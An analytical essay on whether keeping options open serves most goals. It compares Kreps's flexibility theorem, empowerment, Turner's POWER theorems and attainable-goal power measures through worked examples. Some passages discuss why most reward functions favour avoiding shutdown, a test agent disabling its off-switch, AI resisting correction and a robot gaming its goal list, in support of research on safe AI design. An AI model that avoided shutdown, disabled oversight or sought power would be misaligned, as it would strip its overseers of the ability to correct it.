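Suppose a café that serves tea and coffee starts to serve cocoa as well. A customer who knows what they want, finds it without effort and pays nothing for the longer menu can't lose by this. If r is a reward function and A and B are option sets,

max of r over A ∪ B ≥ max of r over A

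because everything in A is still available. The inequality holds for every goal, not just for most, but it doesn't guarantee any gain. Gallow grants that free abilities never do harm and adds that the same is true of free birthday candles and a free ability to dance the Macarena. Nobody concludes from this that intelligent machines will collect birthday candles.

A kiosk that sells eight brands of mineral water offers 3 bits of empowerment, while the original café offers 1. Someone who has just been for a run may prefer the kiosk, and someone who wants coffee will not, but the number of brands has little to do with either preference. Size alone does not guarantee that the best option in a larger set B is at least as good as the best option in a smaller set A.

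Klyubin and colleagues' slogan is to keep your options open, "everything else being equal". Adding cocoa to a menu of tea and coffee meets that condition, but replacing both drinks with eight kinds of water does not. Empowerment rises in both cases, as would any measure that ranks sets of options by size.

### Kreps's theorem on preference for flexibility

If the value of an extra option can range from nothing to a great deal, we need a way to measure it. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Someone who books a restaurant on Monday for Friday might prefer a place that serves both fish and steak to a place that serves only one, because they don't know yet which they will want.

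Kreps considered preferences that rank all the menus made from a finite number of items, and imposed two conditions:

- A menu is at least as good as any part of it.
- If adding some items to a menu doesn't improve it, then adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one doesn't improve that either.

He proved that preferences meet both conditions exactly when the person ranks menus as if they had a list of possible future tastes and expected to choose the best item for whichever taste they turned out to have. Sadowski, an economist at Duke University, writes the value of a menu A as

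V(A) = Σ π(s) × max over x in A of u_s(x)

where s is a possible future taste, π(s) is its weight, and u_s(x) is how good item x is for someone with that taste.

Suppose the diner will want fish with a probability of 60 per cent and steak otherwise, and that the dish they want is worth 10 to them and the other one 4. Then

V(fish) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6

V(steak) = 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4

V(fish and steak) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10

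Having both is better than having either. In general, a new item adds

Σ π(s) × (how much it improves on the best existing item for taste s, or zero if it doesn't)

so an option is valuable only through the tastes for which it would beat everything else on the menu.

Counting options is a special case of Kreps's formula that applies when every option is somebody's favourite. If there are N equally likely tastes, each with a different favourite worth 1 and everything else worth 0, a menu of n options is worth n/N.

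The theorem doesn't specify which tastes to put on the list. In Kreps's version, a person's choices don't even determine the list, since doubling a taste's weight and halving its utilities leaves those choices unchanged. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives people a richer set of menus to choose from, which makes the set of tastes essentially unique. Kreps's formula is the right form for the value of flexibility, but it needs the information about tastes that empowerment leaves out.

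### POWER as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, apply a similar idea to an agent that moves through a world with a finite number of states. In place of future tastes they have a reward prior, and in place of menus they have everything the agent could do from a given state. They call the resulting measure POWER, in capitals, to distinguish it from the everyday word:

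POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

For each reward function R, V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, with each later step discounted by a further factor of γ. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent can't influence it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the theory, gives an example in which an agent has three lasting choices, candy, chocolate or a hug. If the reward for each is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1). The agent can therefore expect a reward of 3/4 per step with all three choices available, compared with 1/2 with only one.

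In a variation, the agent can take the candy at once or wait, and it must wait to reach the chocolate or the hug. If the agent cares only about the next step, waiting is best for half of the reward functions, since candy and waiting have independent rewards. If it cares a lot about the distant future, waiting is best for two thirds of them, because two of the three final outcomes require waiting.

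POWER depends on how much the agent cares about the future. Turner imagines two roommates who agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. The first gains short-term POWER and the second gains long-term POWER. Empowerment instead requires choosing a single horizon, and Turner and colleagues give an example of a state whose empowerment keeps alternating between two values as the horizon grows, one for odd numbers of steps and the other for even.

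Their second comparison between the measures involves two states with equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over its path. From either state, the agent passes through one of several black states and then reaches one of several red states. From the first, the choice of black state restricts which red states the agent can reach, while from the second it can reach any red state through any black one.

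For example, one restaurant might offer two set menus, soup followed by fish or salad followed by steak, while another lets guests combine either starter with either main course. In both restaurants, a guest can end up with either of two dishes at each course, so empowerment is 1 bit whether the horizon is one course or two. But a guest who likes soup and steak can have both only in the second restaurant. If the four dishes have independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best meal is worth 1.23 on average with set menus and 1.33 with free choice.

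Turner and colleagues acknowledge that one could repair empowerment by counting whole paths, which gives 1 bit for the set menus and 2 bits for free choice. But counting whole paths also lets Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' toggle board outscore the open rooms by an arbitrarily large margin, given enough steps. POWER can give credit for control over the path without this side effect, because a reward prior can make all the toggle patterns equally worthless. If the prior instead gives every pattern an independent reward, POWER also scores the board higher in many cases. POWER thus adds to empowerment a way to include information about goals, and the quality of its results depends on that information.

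### What "most reward functions" means

Almost any state can have the highest POWER, depending on the prior over reward functions. If only death is rewarded, being dead has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted results that don't depend on a particular prior, so they compare each reward function with versions that shuffle the same rewards among the states.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the method with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign them:

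| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six reward assignments. When the ghost has the highest reward, swapping its reward with either the cherry's or the apple's produces an assignment in which going right is best. Each assignment that favours death therefore has two counterparts that favour survival.

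Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its *orbit*. They call an action better for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative. The same definition works for priors, except that the rearrangements change which state has which distribution of rewards.

Their theorem requires a symmetry in the world. Everything the agent can do after action b must have a counterpart among the things it can do after action a. More exactly, there must be a way to swap pairs of states that turns each possible future after b into a possible future after a. Turner and colleagues then say that a's options contain a *copy* of b's. The agent must also have no other way to reach the states behind either action. The proof then works as in Pac-Man:

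1. Take any reward function for which b is strictly better than a.
2. Swap the rewards of the paired states. Action a can now achieve at least what b could achieve before, so a is strictly better than b.
3. Two different reward functions are still different after the same swap.
4. So each orbit has at least as many members that favour a as members that favour b.

If a also leads to something useful that has no counterpart after b, then in some orbits more reward functions favour a than b. By a related theorem, agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future tend to end up in the larger of two sets of lasting outcomes, even if the routes to the two sets differ. If being switched off is a single state that the agent can never leave, and the agent could otherwise reach many lasting outcomes, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

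The result applies to choices between separate sets of futures, and a move that gives more POWER is not always better. Turner and colleagues prove this with an example whose figures can be reproduced using three rooms in a row. An agent can enter the first or second room directly, can stay in any room for good, and can move only forwards, one room at a time. When the future matters greatly, the first room has a POWER of 3/4 because it gives access to all three rooms, and the second has a POWER of 2/3 because it gives access to two. Yet the agent should enter the first room only if it is the best of the three, which is true for a third of reward functions. For the rest, entering the first room delays the agent's arrival at the best one.

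### Ten lamp patterns or two meals

This kind of counting works poorly when one of the sets is full of outcomes that hardly differ. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms and can't go back. In one room it can set a lamp to any of 10 patterns, and in the other it can have either of 2 meals. The lamp room offers log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of empowerment and the meal room offers 1 bit.

First let all 12 outcomes have independent rewards, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies in the lamp room 10 times in 12. Now suppose that all lamp patterns are worth the same, whatever that worth is. There are then only three independent rewards, one for the lamp and one for each meal, and the lamp room contains the best outcome 1 time in 3. The table adds two further cases:

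| How rewards vary | Chance that the lamp room has the best outcome | Average best reward, lamp room | Average best reward, meal room |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 outcomes independent | 10 in 12 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Only warm or cold light matters | 1 in 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All patterns worth the same | 1 in 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| All patterns worth nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The number of patterns and the empowerment of each room do not change from row to row. Which room is better depends on how independently the rewards of different patterns vary.

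The theorem about most reward functions still applies to all four rows, because the lamp room contains a copy of the meal room. Swapping the two meals with any two patterns shows this. Suppose a hungry person values one meal at 1, the other at 0.5 and every pattern at 0. There are 132 ways to distribute these rewards over the 12 outcomes, and in 110 of them the best outcome is a lamp pattern. The lamp room is therefore the better choice for five times as many reward functions in this orbit as the meal room.

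But few people would have any of those 110 reward functions, each of which gives a high reward to one particular lamp pattern and mostly equal rewards to the others. Only six rearrangements keep the patterns' rewards equal to each other, and the lamp wins in two of them. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The count gives the hungry person's reward function the same weight as each of the 110. Uneven reward priors weaken Ji and colleagues' guarantee for empowerment for much the same reason.

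### Random desires and Russian roulette

Gallow tests the instrumental argument on Sia, an imagined superintelligent agent, under the assumption most favourable to the argument, that her desires are a random draw from all possible desires. How much she likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes another, and on average she likes every world equally. Even then, in a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. This holds even if one act has a thousand possible consequences and the other has one, because Sia would not control which of the thousand occurred. With three or more acts, Gallow finds a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

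More options matter if Sia will get to choose among them later. In one of Gallow's examples, she is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes, the first is the best only one time in ten, so she should wait nine times in ten. Gallow accepts this bias towards later choices, which the instrumental argument predicts. But the bias depends on the independence assumption. If the last nine prizes were identical mugs, and she didn't care which mug she got or when, she would wait only half of the time.

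An agent with random desires can be biased towards later choices without being biased towards survival. Suppose Sia, such an agent, can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Gallow shows that an agent that picks a complete plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more plans start with playing. The odds would be even with a single round, but with two rounds and desires drawn from bell-shaped distributions, about 64 per cent of possible desires lead her to play.

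People find this absurd because they know that death is worse for almost everyone than the end of a game. Randomly chosen desires don't reflect that knowledge. So assuming that desires are random makes keeping options open look useful for most goals, but it also makes survival no better than any other outcome.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The dispute doesn't affect the argument about options.

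### Thorstad's Dreamland

Thorstad distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will do. Money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict that AI systems will disempower humanity, one would have to show that they will pursue power no matter how much this harms others, and a theorem about keeping options open doesn't show that. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors.

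Thorstad also questions whether the orbits bear on how any agent behaves. An agent that is unsure about its rewards acts on its own probabilities, not on how a rearranged version of them would rank its options. The counting must therefore be about agents that somebody might have built instead, and the argument then depends on the assumption that designers could easily have ended up with any of the rearrangements. In Thorstad's example, an agent can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a decent agent to harm her.

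Thorstad's most direct challenge to counting reward functions is an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single state of being switched off with a huge network of states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so most reward functions favour going there.

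Turner and colleagues could answer that a sensible agent would see all these states as nearly the same. But then the number of states doesn't matter, so the fact that being switched off is only one state among many no longer makes it look bad. Or they could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, which would give people an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless.

The lamp room is a small version of Dreamland, and the first answer seems right for both. We can develop that answer by grouping together outcomes that plausible goals don't distinguish. All the ways of counting sheep would then form one group, while outcomes in the outside world would form many, since people and machines have goals that depend on what happens there. This restores the conclusion that most plausible goals favour staying out of Dreamland, but it relies on knowledge about goals, which counting outcomes was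 supposed to make unnecessary.

### Agents that are not optimal

Another objection to the 2019 theorems is that they describe only perfect agents. In their follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli replace perfection with *retargetability*. A decision procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if every setting that leads to A can be rearranged into one that leads to B. If each setting that leads to A can be rearranged in n such ways, and all the resulting settings are different, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

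Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers far more than perfect agents. One of their example decision-makers takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost on a 1 and to the fruit otherwise. Another tries out actions, estimates their rewards and then repeats whichever seemed best. The theorem doesn't apply to a "stubborn" chooser that always goes to the ghost, because no setting changes its behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be easier to retarget and will therefore produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

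Retargetability is a good answer to people who doubt that real agents are optimal, but it doesn't help with the lamps, because the theorem still counts all settings equally. In the paper's discussion of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the result depends on what one counts. The player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If rewards depend on the first action, four times as many settings favour one of the other actions. But if the player will die unless they climb down, and rewards depend on where the player ends up, most settings favour the ladder. Both counts are correct, and we can choose between them only if we know what the goals are about.

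Turner's view of the theorems has changed. In a doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) suggested that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals it might have conflict with ours. In May 2023 Turner added a note to the informal account, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's main criticism was that the theory is unrealistic about what reward does. Reward changes how an agent behaves during training, but the trained agent need not have reward as its goal. Counting reward functions is therefore not the same as counting the goals trained agents will have.

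This is a serious problem for predicting how AI systems will behave. It matters less for the question of whether options are useful, which is about how well an agent *could* do at various goals. The mathematics is sound on that question, but its weak point is that it gives every rearrangement equal weight.

### What options cost

All the results so far assume that options take nothing to keep, but most take money, time or attention. With independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second option raises the average best reward by 0.17, a sixth by 0.024 and a seventh by 0.018. If maintaining each option reduces the total reward by 0.02, an agent should stop at six. An agent that maximises empowerment would keep adding options, because the formula doesn't subtract that loss.

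Having more options also has drawbacks. Gallow points out that a longer menu takes longer to read, that it is reasonable to prefer a curated list, and that having more options than others may cause resentment.

Some options are available in principle but not in practice. Turner and colleagues note that a reader could pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Their example has two rooms, one with two outcomes that are easy to find and another with three, two of which each require exactly the right action out of an astronomical number. A perfect agent should prefer the room with three outcomes, where its expected reward is 3/4 rather than 2/3. An agent that will never find the two hidden outcomes can expect only 1/2 there, so it should choose the other room. Empowerment favours the room with hidden outcomes whether or not the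 agent knows how to reach them.

Even free and obvious options can harm an agent that doesn't trust its future choices. A dieter may prefer a restaurant with only salads to one that also serves cake, which violates Kreps's first condition. Dekel and colleagues extended the theory to cover such preferences for commitment.

Commitment can also benefit agents who have no weakness of will. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only paperclips, and a perfect predictor has given her 100 if it foresaw that she would later hand one back, and none otherwise. She can give up 90 paperclips now to avoid hearing the prediction. If she hears it, she will have no reason to hand one back, so the predictor will have foreseen this and given her nothing. Gallow assumes that she chooses whatever she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen, so she will hand one back if she doesn't know the prediction. Avoiding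 the prediction therefore leaves her with 100 − 91 = 9. If she could bind herself in advance to hand one back, she would end up with 99, so giving up the option to refuse is worth 90 paperclips to her.

Finally, an option that nobody uses achieves nothing. Turner compares sensible agents to consumers, who earn money in order to spend it. An agent that maximises POWER or empowerment at every step would instead stay forever at a crossroads from which it could move permanently to one of six places. If the rewards at the crossroads and the six places are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, staying gives 0.5 per step on average, and moving to the best of the six gives 0.86.

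### The version that survives

The instrumental claim holds if it is about adding options. An extra option is useful if the agent might have a goal that it would serve better than anything already available. Its value is greater the more likely that goal is and the better the option would serve it, but whatever the agent gives up to get and keep the option must be subtracted. This is Kreps's formula with that subtraction added, and none of the counterexamples contradict it.

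It also explains why the usual examples are so convincing. Someone who buys a corkscrew or earns more money can still do nearly everything they could do before, apart from what they gave up in exchange. Staying alive is similar, because a living agent can usually still die later, while a dead one can do nothing else. This is a better argument for the usefulness of survival than counting the states that can follow it, because it doesn't depend on how finely we divide those states. It fails for goals in which dying soon matters in itself, and for lives bad enough that delaying death does harm.

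By contrast, in the examples of the toggle board, the remote control and the prisoner's wall colours, the agent must give up some options to get others. The claim that more options serve almost any goal then requires an assumption, something like independent rewards of similar size. That assumption is sometimes reasonable. In Turner's example, someone travelling to a random point on Earth should usually start by driving to the nearest airport, because the possible destinations are spread over the whole planet and the airport brings most of them closer. But the airport is a detour for someone who wants to visit a neighbour.

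## Measures of control that refer to goals

An option is only worth having for the goals it might serve, so a measure of useful control has to refer to goals. Ji and colleagues similarly conclude from their negative results that a general link between control and usefulness needs a formula in which information and reward agree. Researchers have reintroduced goals in three main ways: by adding empowerment to an ordinary reward, by penalising agents for changing what they could achieve under other rewards, and by counting attainable goals instead of outcomes.

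Four of the earlier cases make good tests: the board of seven toggles against the four rooms, the television with 1,000 selectable channels against the reliable workshop, the lift with crossed wires, and the 1,024 points within a millimetre against two places 100 metres apart.

### Adding empowerment to a reward

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, train an agent to maximise the average of

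Σ γᵗ [α R(s, a) + β log (p(a | s′, s) / π(a | s))]

Here R is the task reward, γ discounts later steps, and α and β are weights that the designer sets. The agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and p(a | s′, s) is the probability that an observer would assign to that action after seeing the next state s′. The ratio is large when the next state reveals the action, and the average of its logarithm is the mutual information between action and next state. In a second version, the agent first learns how much control each state offers and then receives that amount as a fixed bonus for being in that state.

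With β at zero, this is ordinary reward maximisation, and with α at zero the agent only seeks control. Leibfried and colleagues show the transition on a grid with a goal in the lower left. Cells near the goal have the highest values when only the reward counts, but when only control counts, the highest values are in the upper right, where the agent can reach the most cells.

An agent's behaviour can change abruptly as the weight on empowerment increases. Suppose an agent on the five-by-five board earns α for every step it spends on a target in the corner, plus β times its two-step empowerment at each step. Staying on the target earns α + 2.58β per step, and waiting in the centre earns 3.70β. Once β exceeds about 0.9α, an agent that cares about the long run leaves the target and doesn't return.

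No single weight β is safe everywhere, because the safe weight depends on how much useless control is available. Let α be the assistant's reward if the person reaches the right room. Opening the rooms then scores α + 3.70β and switching on the board scores 9β, so the assistant opens the rooms only if α is more than 5.30β. With 63 toggles, α must exceed 14.3β, and with seven toggles and 100 steps, it must exceed 291β. Because the number of bits can grow without limit while the reward cannot, any β above zero is too large for some board. The same is true of television channels and tiny distinctions.

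The reward does settle the case of the lift. Both wirings offer equal empowerment, but only one takes passengers where they want to go.

In tests with simulated robots, the empowerment bonus often sped up early learning but did not consistently lead to better final results than a strong standard method. Leibfried and colleagues explain that reward and empowerment may conflict when high rewards lie in states that offer little control. They suggest changing the weights during training. A bonus that fades to nothing seems sensible as a training aid, since it can help an agent find the reward without changing its final goal. But this approach still requires someone to supply a reward, which empowerment was meant to make unnecessary.

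### Keeping other rewards attainable

A second approach uses rewards other than the one for the agent's task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) presents *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. AUP addresses the problem that designers often specify a reward badly and notice only later. Correcting the reward then won't repair equipment that a factory robot has already broken.

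The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards in addition to its task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most of auxiliary reward i that the agent could expect to collect after taking action a in state s. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, wait)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that after waiting the agent could still collect 10 units of each of two auxiliary rewards, and that breaking a vase would reduce the second to 4. The penalty is 6/20 = 0.3 times λ. An action that raised the second to 16 would cost the same.

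The penalty covers gains to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent about to be shut down can greatly increase the reward it could collect by disabling the switch, so a penalty for losses alone would not deter it. In one of Turner's five small test worlds, a version that penalised only losses did disable the switch. The full version, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, passed all five tests. An ordinary learner failed three of them by pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling the switch.

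Each auxiliary reward in these tests gave every state an independent random value between 0 and 1, so none contained information about crates or people. In the crate world, about five of them were enough. This is some of the best evidence for keeping options open in general, because it shows that an agent can protect a goal it hasn't been told about by protecting its ability to pursue arbitrary ones.

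These worlds had only dozens of states, though, and nothing like a board of toggles. We can calculate the penalty from random rewards in a world with such a board if the assistant protected the person's abilities instead of its own. Suppose the rooms start open, the person has three steps, and each auxiliary reward assigns an independent random value between 0 and 1 to every final state. The best of the five final positions (the hub and four rooms) is worth 0.83 on average. If the assistant only shuts the rooms, the person is left with the hub, worth 0.50 on average, so the average penalty before scaling is 0.33 per auxiliary reward. If it shuts the rooms and switches on the board, the person can reach 64 patterns, and the average penalty drops to 0.15.

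Both actions are equally bad for someone who wants a room, but with random rewards, the patterns count as compensation. Almost all of the 0.15 penalty is for *gaining* control, and a version that counted only losses would give about 0.001. With one auxiliary reward for each room instead, both actions would get the same large penalty.

AUP also preserves whatever situation the agent starts in, so if the rooms are shut at first, it penalises opening them. That makes it suitable for limiting damage but not for deciding how to help. However, it gives the agent no reason to move to the television, because it penalises gaining control as much as losing it.

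Crossing the wires incurs no penalty, because Qᵢ assumes the best possible action, and a passenger who always took the best action would press the other button. The penalty for losing tiny distinctions depends on the auxiliary rewards. If these are smooth, the penalty for losing the choice among the 1,024 points is very small. If they are independent, it averages 0.50, three times the penalty for losing the choice between two distant places.

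### Later results with auxiliary rewards

Turner next tried AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent had a building or clearing task, and disturbing fragile green patterns counted as a side effect. Random rewards over so many states would be very hard to learn, so Turner trained a network to compress what the agent saw into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward.

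On four tasks, the agent caused between 28 and about 75 per cent of the side effects of an ordinary agent. It earned about as much task reward or more on three of the tasks, and less on the fourth. A cruder auxiliary reward, a random projection of the screen, worked well on only one task. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, which surprised Turner. So one uninformative reward can be enough in a large world, but the choice of reward matters more than it seemed to in the small worlds.

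A third experiment measured the benefit for unknown goals directly. Agents acted for ten steps in two of the small worlds, then learned their true reward and pursued it perfectly. Across 1,000 random true rewards, AUP beat an ordinary agent 78 per cent of the time in the crate world but only 49 per cent in the world with the pedestrian, a difference Turner could not explain.

Turner also proved how an agent should act while it waits to learn its goal. If it has a fixed chance p of learning the goal at each step, it should weigh its expected reward now against its expected ability to earn the true reward later, giving the second a weight of p/(1 − p), which is 1/9 when p is 10 per cent. The second term is closely related to POWER, which averages over possible rewards, so the agent needs probabilities for those rewards. Turner acknowledges that these probabilities are hard to specify. Turner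 did not derive AUP from the theorem.

*Be Considerate* (2021) has an agent consider how its actions affect the abilities of others, which could prevent some harm to them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the original AUP: designers must compute the best attainable value for every auxiliary reward, have no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and get no guarantee of how often the agent will violate that level.

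### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham don't use rewards at all. In their framework, a goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. C(s, g) is the person's goal-attainment probability for goal g from state s, discounted for delay. It is 1 if s already satisfies the goal and 0 if the episode has ended without success. Otherwise

C(s, g) = γ × average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′

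The average depends on how the person would behave while pursuing g, including any mistakes, and on what everyone else does. If a goal lies behind two doors that each open with probability 0.9, a failed attempt is final, and γ is 0.99, then C = (0.99 × 0.9)² ≈ 0.79. Heitzig and Potham give axioms for C that allow a range of recursions, and they call their choice of the simplest one pragmatic.

The person's power combines these chances over all goals on a list:

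power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The derivation of this formula from seven axioms goes as follows:

1. Power depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. It changes continuously and rises whenever any goal becomes more attainable. A goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect their ranking, and a goal nobody can reach adds nothing. Together these four axioms imply that power is some increasing function of a sum Σ f(C).
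2. Making an already likely goal more likely, at the expense of a less likely one, increases power. This means that f curves upwards.
3. Multiplying all chances by the same factor, as a delay would, doesn't change which of two states offers more power. The only suitable functions are multiples of C^ζ, with ζ above 1.
4. The power in two independent situations adds up. When goals combine, their chances multiply, so the sums multiply too, and only a logarithm turns that product into a sum.

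The exponent ζ gives more weight to outcomes that a person can bring about reliably. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses has a 50 per cent chance of reaching any given one of four outcomes, and scores log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 partly for symmetry. If exactly one of k outcomes will occur and the person controls which, their power is log₂ k. If each outcome occurs with probability 1/k whatever the person does, their power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k when ζ = 2.

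An assistant that maximises this power limits the length of its menus because C includes mistakes, whereas one that maximises empowerment would offer endless menus. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular other one. With ζ = 2, the menu that maximises this power has about 19 items. But the person gets the right item only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a menu of five. The longer menu scores higher because the formula adds up chances over all the goals a person might have, so extra goals can make up for more frequent mistakes. A larger ζ would shorten the menu.

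### How the three approaches perform

For the third approach, suppose the list contains goals at a scale people care about: each room or the hub, each product or no product, each floor, and each place. We can ignore discounting and set ζ = 2. The reward column assumes the useful result is worth α.

| Test | Reward plus empowerment | AUP, applied to the affected person or agent | Counting attainable goals |
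|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle board | Opens the rooms only if α > 5.30β | Keeps open rooms open and shut rooms shut | Opens the rooms (2.32 bits against 0) |
| Selectable television | Stays in the workshop only if α > 6.97β | Has no reason to move to the television | Stays in the workshop (3.17 bits against 0) |
| Scrambled lift | Prefers correct wiring if the reward depends on it | Cannot tell the wirings apart | Prefers correct wiring (1.39 bits against 0) |
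| Tiny distinctions | Prefers them if there are enough, for any β above zero | Gives them little weight if the auxiliary rewards are smooth | Prefers two distant places (1 bit against 0) |

Counting attainable goals is the only approach that gets all four cases right, but the result for the lift depends on the model of the passenger. If the model assumes that passengers immediately work out the crossed wires, both wirings give 1.39 bits. The other three results depend on the list of goals.

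### If every outcome is a goal

Suppose instead that each pattern of toggles is a separate goal. With three steps, the person at the board can attain 64 goals, or 6 bits, while the person with open rooms can still attain only five, or 2.32 bits, so the assistant switches on the board. Similarly, the television counterexample returns if every channel is a goal, and the problem of tiny distinctions returns if every point is a goal.

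When outcomes don't depend on chance and people make no mistakes, the number of attainable goals equals the number of reachable outcomes. Power therefore equals empowerment for every value of ζ, and a preference for reliability doesn't help.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, power is still at least as large as empowerment for a single choice by a fully rational person if ζ is 1. To prove this, Heitzig and Potham take the highest probability that any action gives each outcome and add these probabilities to get Z. Dividing each of them by Z gives a reference distribution. No action makes any outcome more than Z times as likely as it is under the reference, so for every action, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is at most log₂ Z. Mutual information can't exceed the average of these values over the actions, whatever reference one uses. So empowerment is at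 most log₂ Z, which equals the person's power.

For the pilot who hits the right village 80 per cent of the time, Z = 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so power is 0.68 bits, while empowerment is 0.28 bits. When ζ is above 1, the theorem guarantees less, because it subtracts ζ − 1 times the uncertainty that remains after the choice.

### Who writes the list of goals

The list of goals thus determines whether useless control counts, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can be distorted or manipulated. Some goals may appear in many more variations than others, and some may be much broader. Suppose a person can enter the kitchen but not the garden. If the list has one goal for each, their power is zero bits. If someone splits the kitchen goal into 100 versions, one for each place to stand, their power rises to 6.64 bits, even though they still can't enter the garden.

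Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues state that a robot maximising this kind of power can game the choice of goals. They examine the problem and a possible fix in a separate manuscript. Heitzig and Potham also warn of "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets and world models, and call for independent attempts to break the approach.

One remedy they suggest is to derive the list mechanically by making every state a goal. This prevents anyone from tailoring the list to particular goals, but it also makes worthless control count again. In their version for worlds where each history leads to its own state, the toggle board scores log₂ 585 ≈ 9.19 bits over three steps and the open rooms score log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A year earlier, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had rejected single-state goals as too specific for complex environments.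 They also noted that such a list would cause problems when someone refined the model of the world. For the dimmer with 256 settings, for example, a more detailed description would turn one goal into many.

Heitzig and Potham argue against trying to learn what each person wants, because people's goals change, behaviour doesn't reveal them uniquely, and predictions of them will always be uncertain. An assistant that acts on a wrong guess may remove options the person needs. They would rather draw a broad list of possible goals from general data about human goals, perhaps from what language models have learned, and treat every goal on it equally. Their working hypothesis is that such an assistant could be both safe and useful.

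This is a good argument against relying on one guess, but it doesn't justify equal weights. If the list includes 16 wall colours, each counts as much as getting out of the cell. Someone also has to decide what goes on the list and how finely to divide it, and those decisions already reflect many judgements about what matters.

Heitzig and Potham mention an intermediate approach, in which the assistant starts out ignorant and gradually learns which goals are more likely. The sum over goals then becomes weighted, Σ w(g) C(s, g)^ζ, where w(g) is the current probability of goal g. An assistant that maximises this sum would switch on the board only if the person was more likely to want a new pattern than a room, regardless of the number of toggles.
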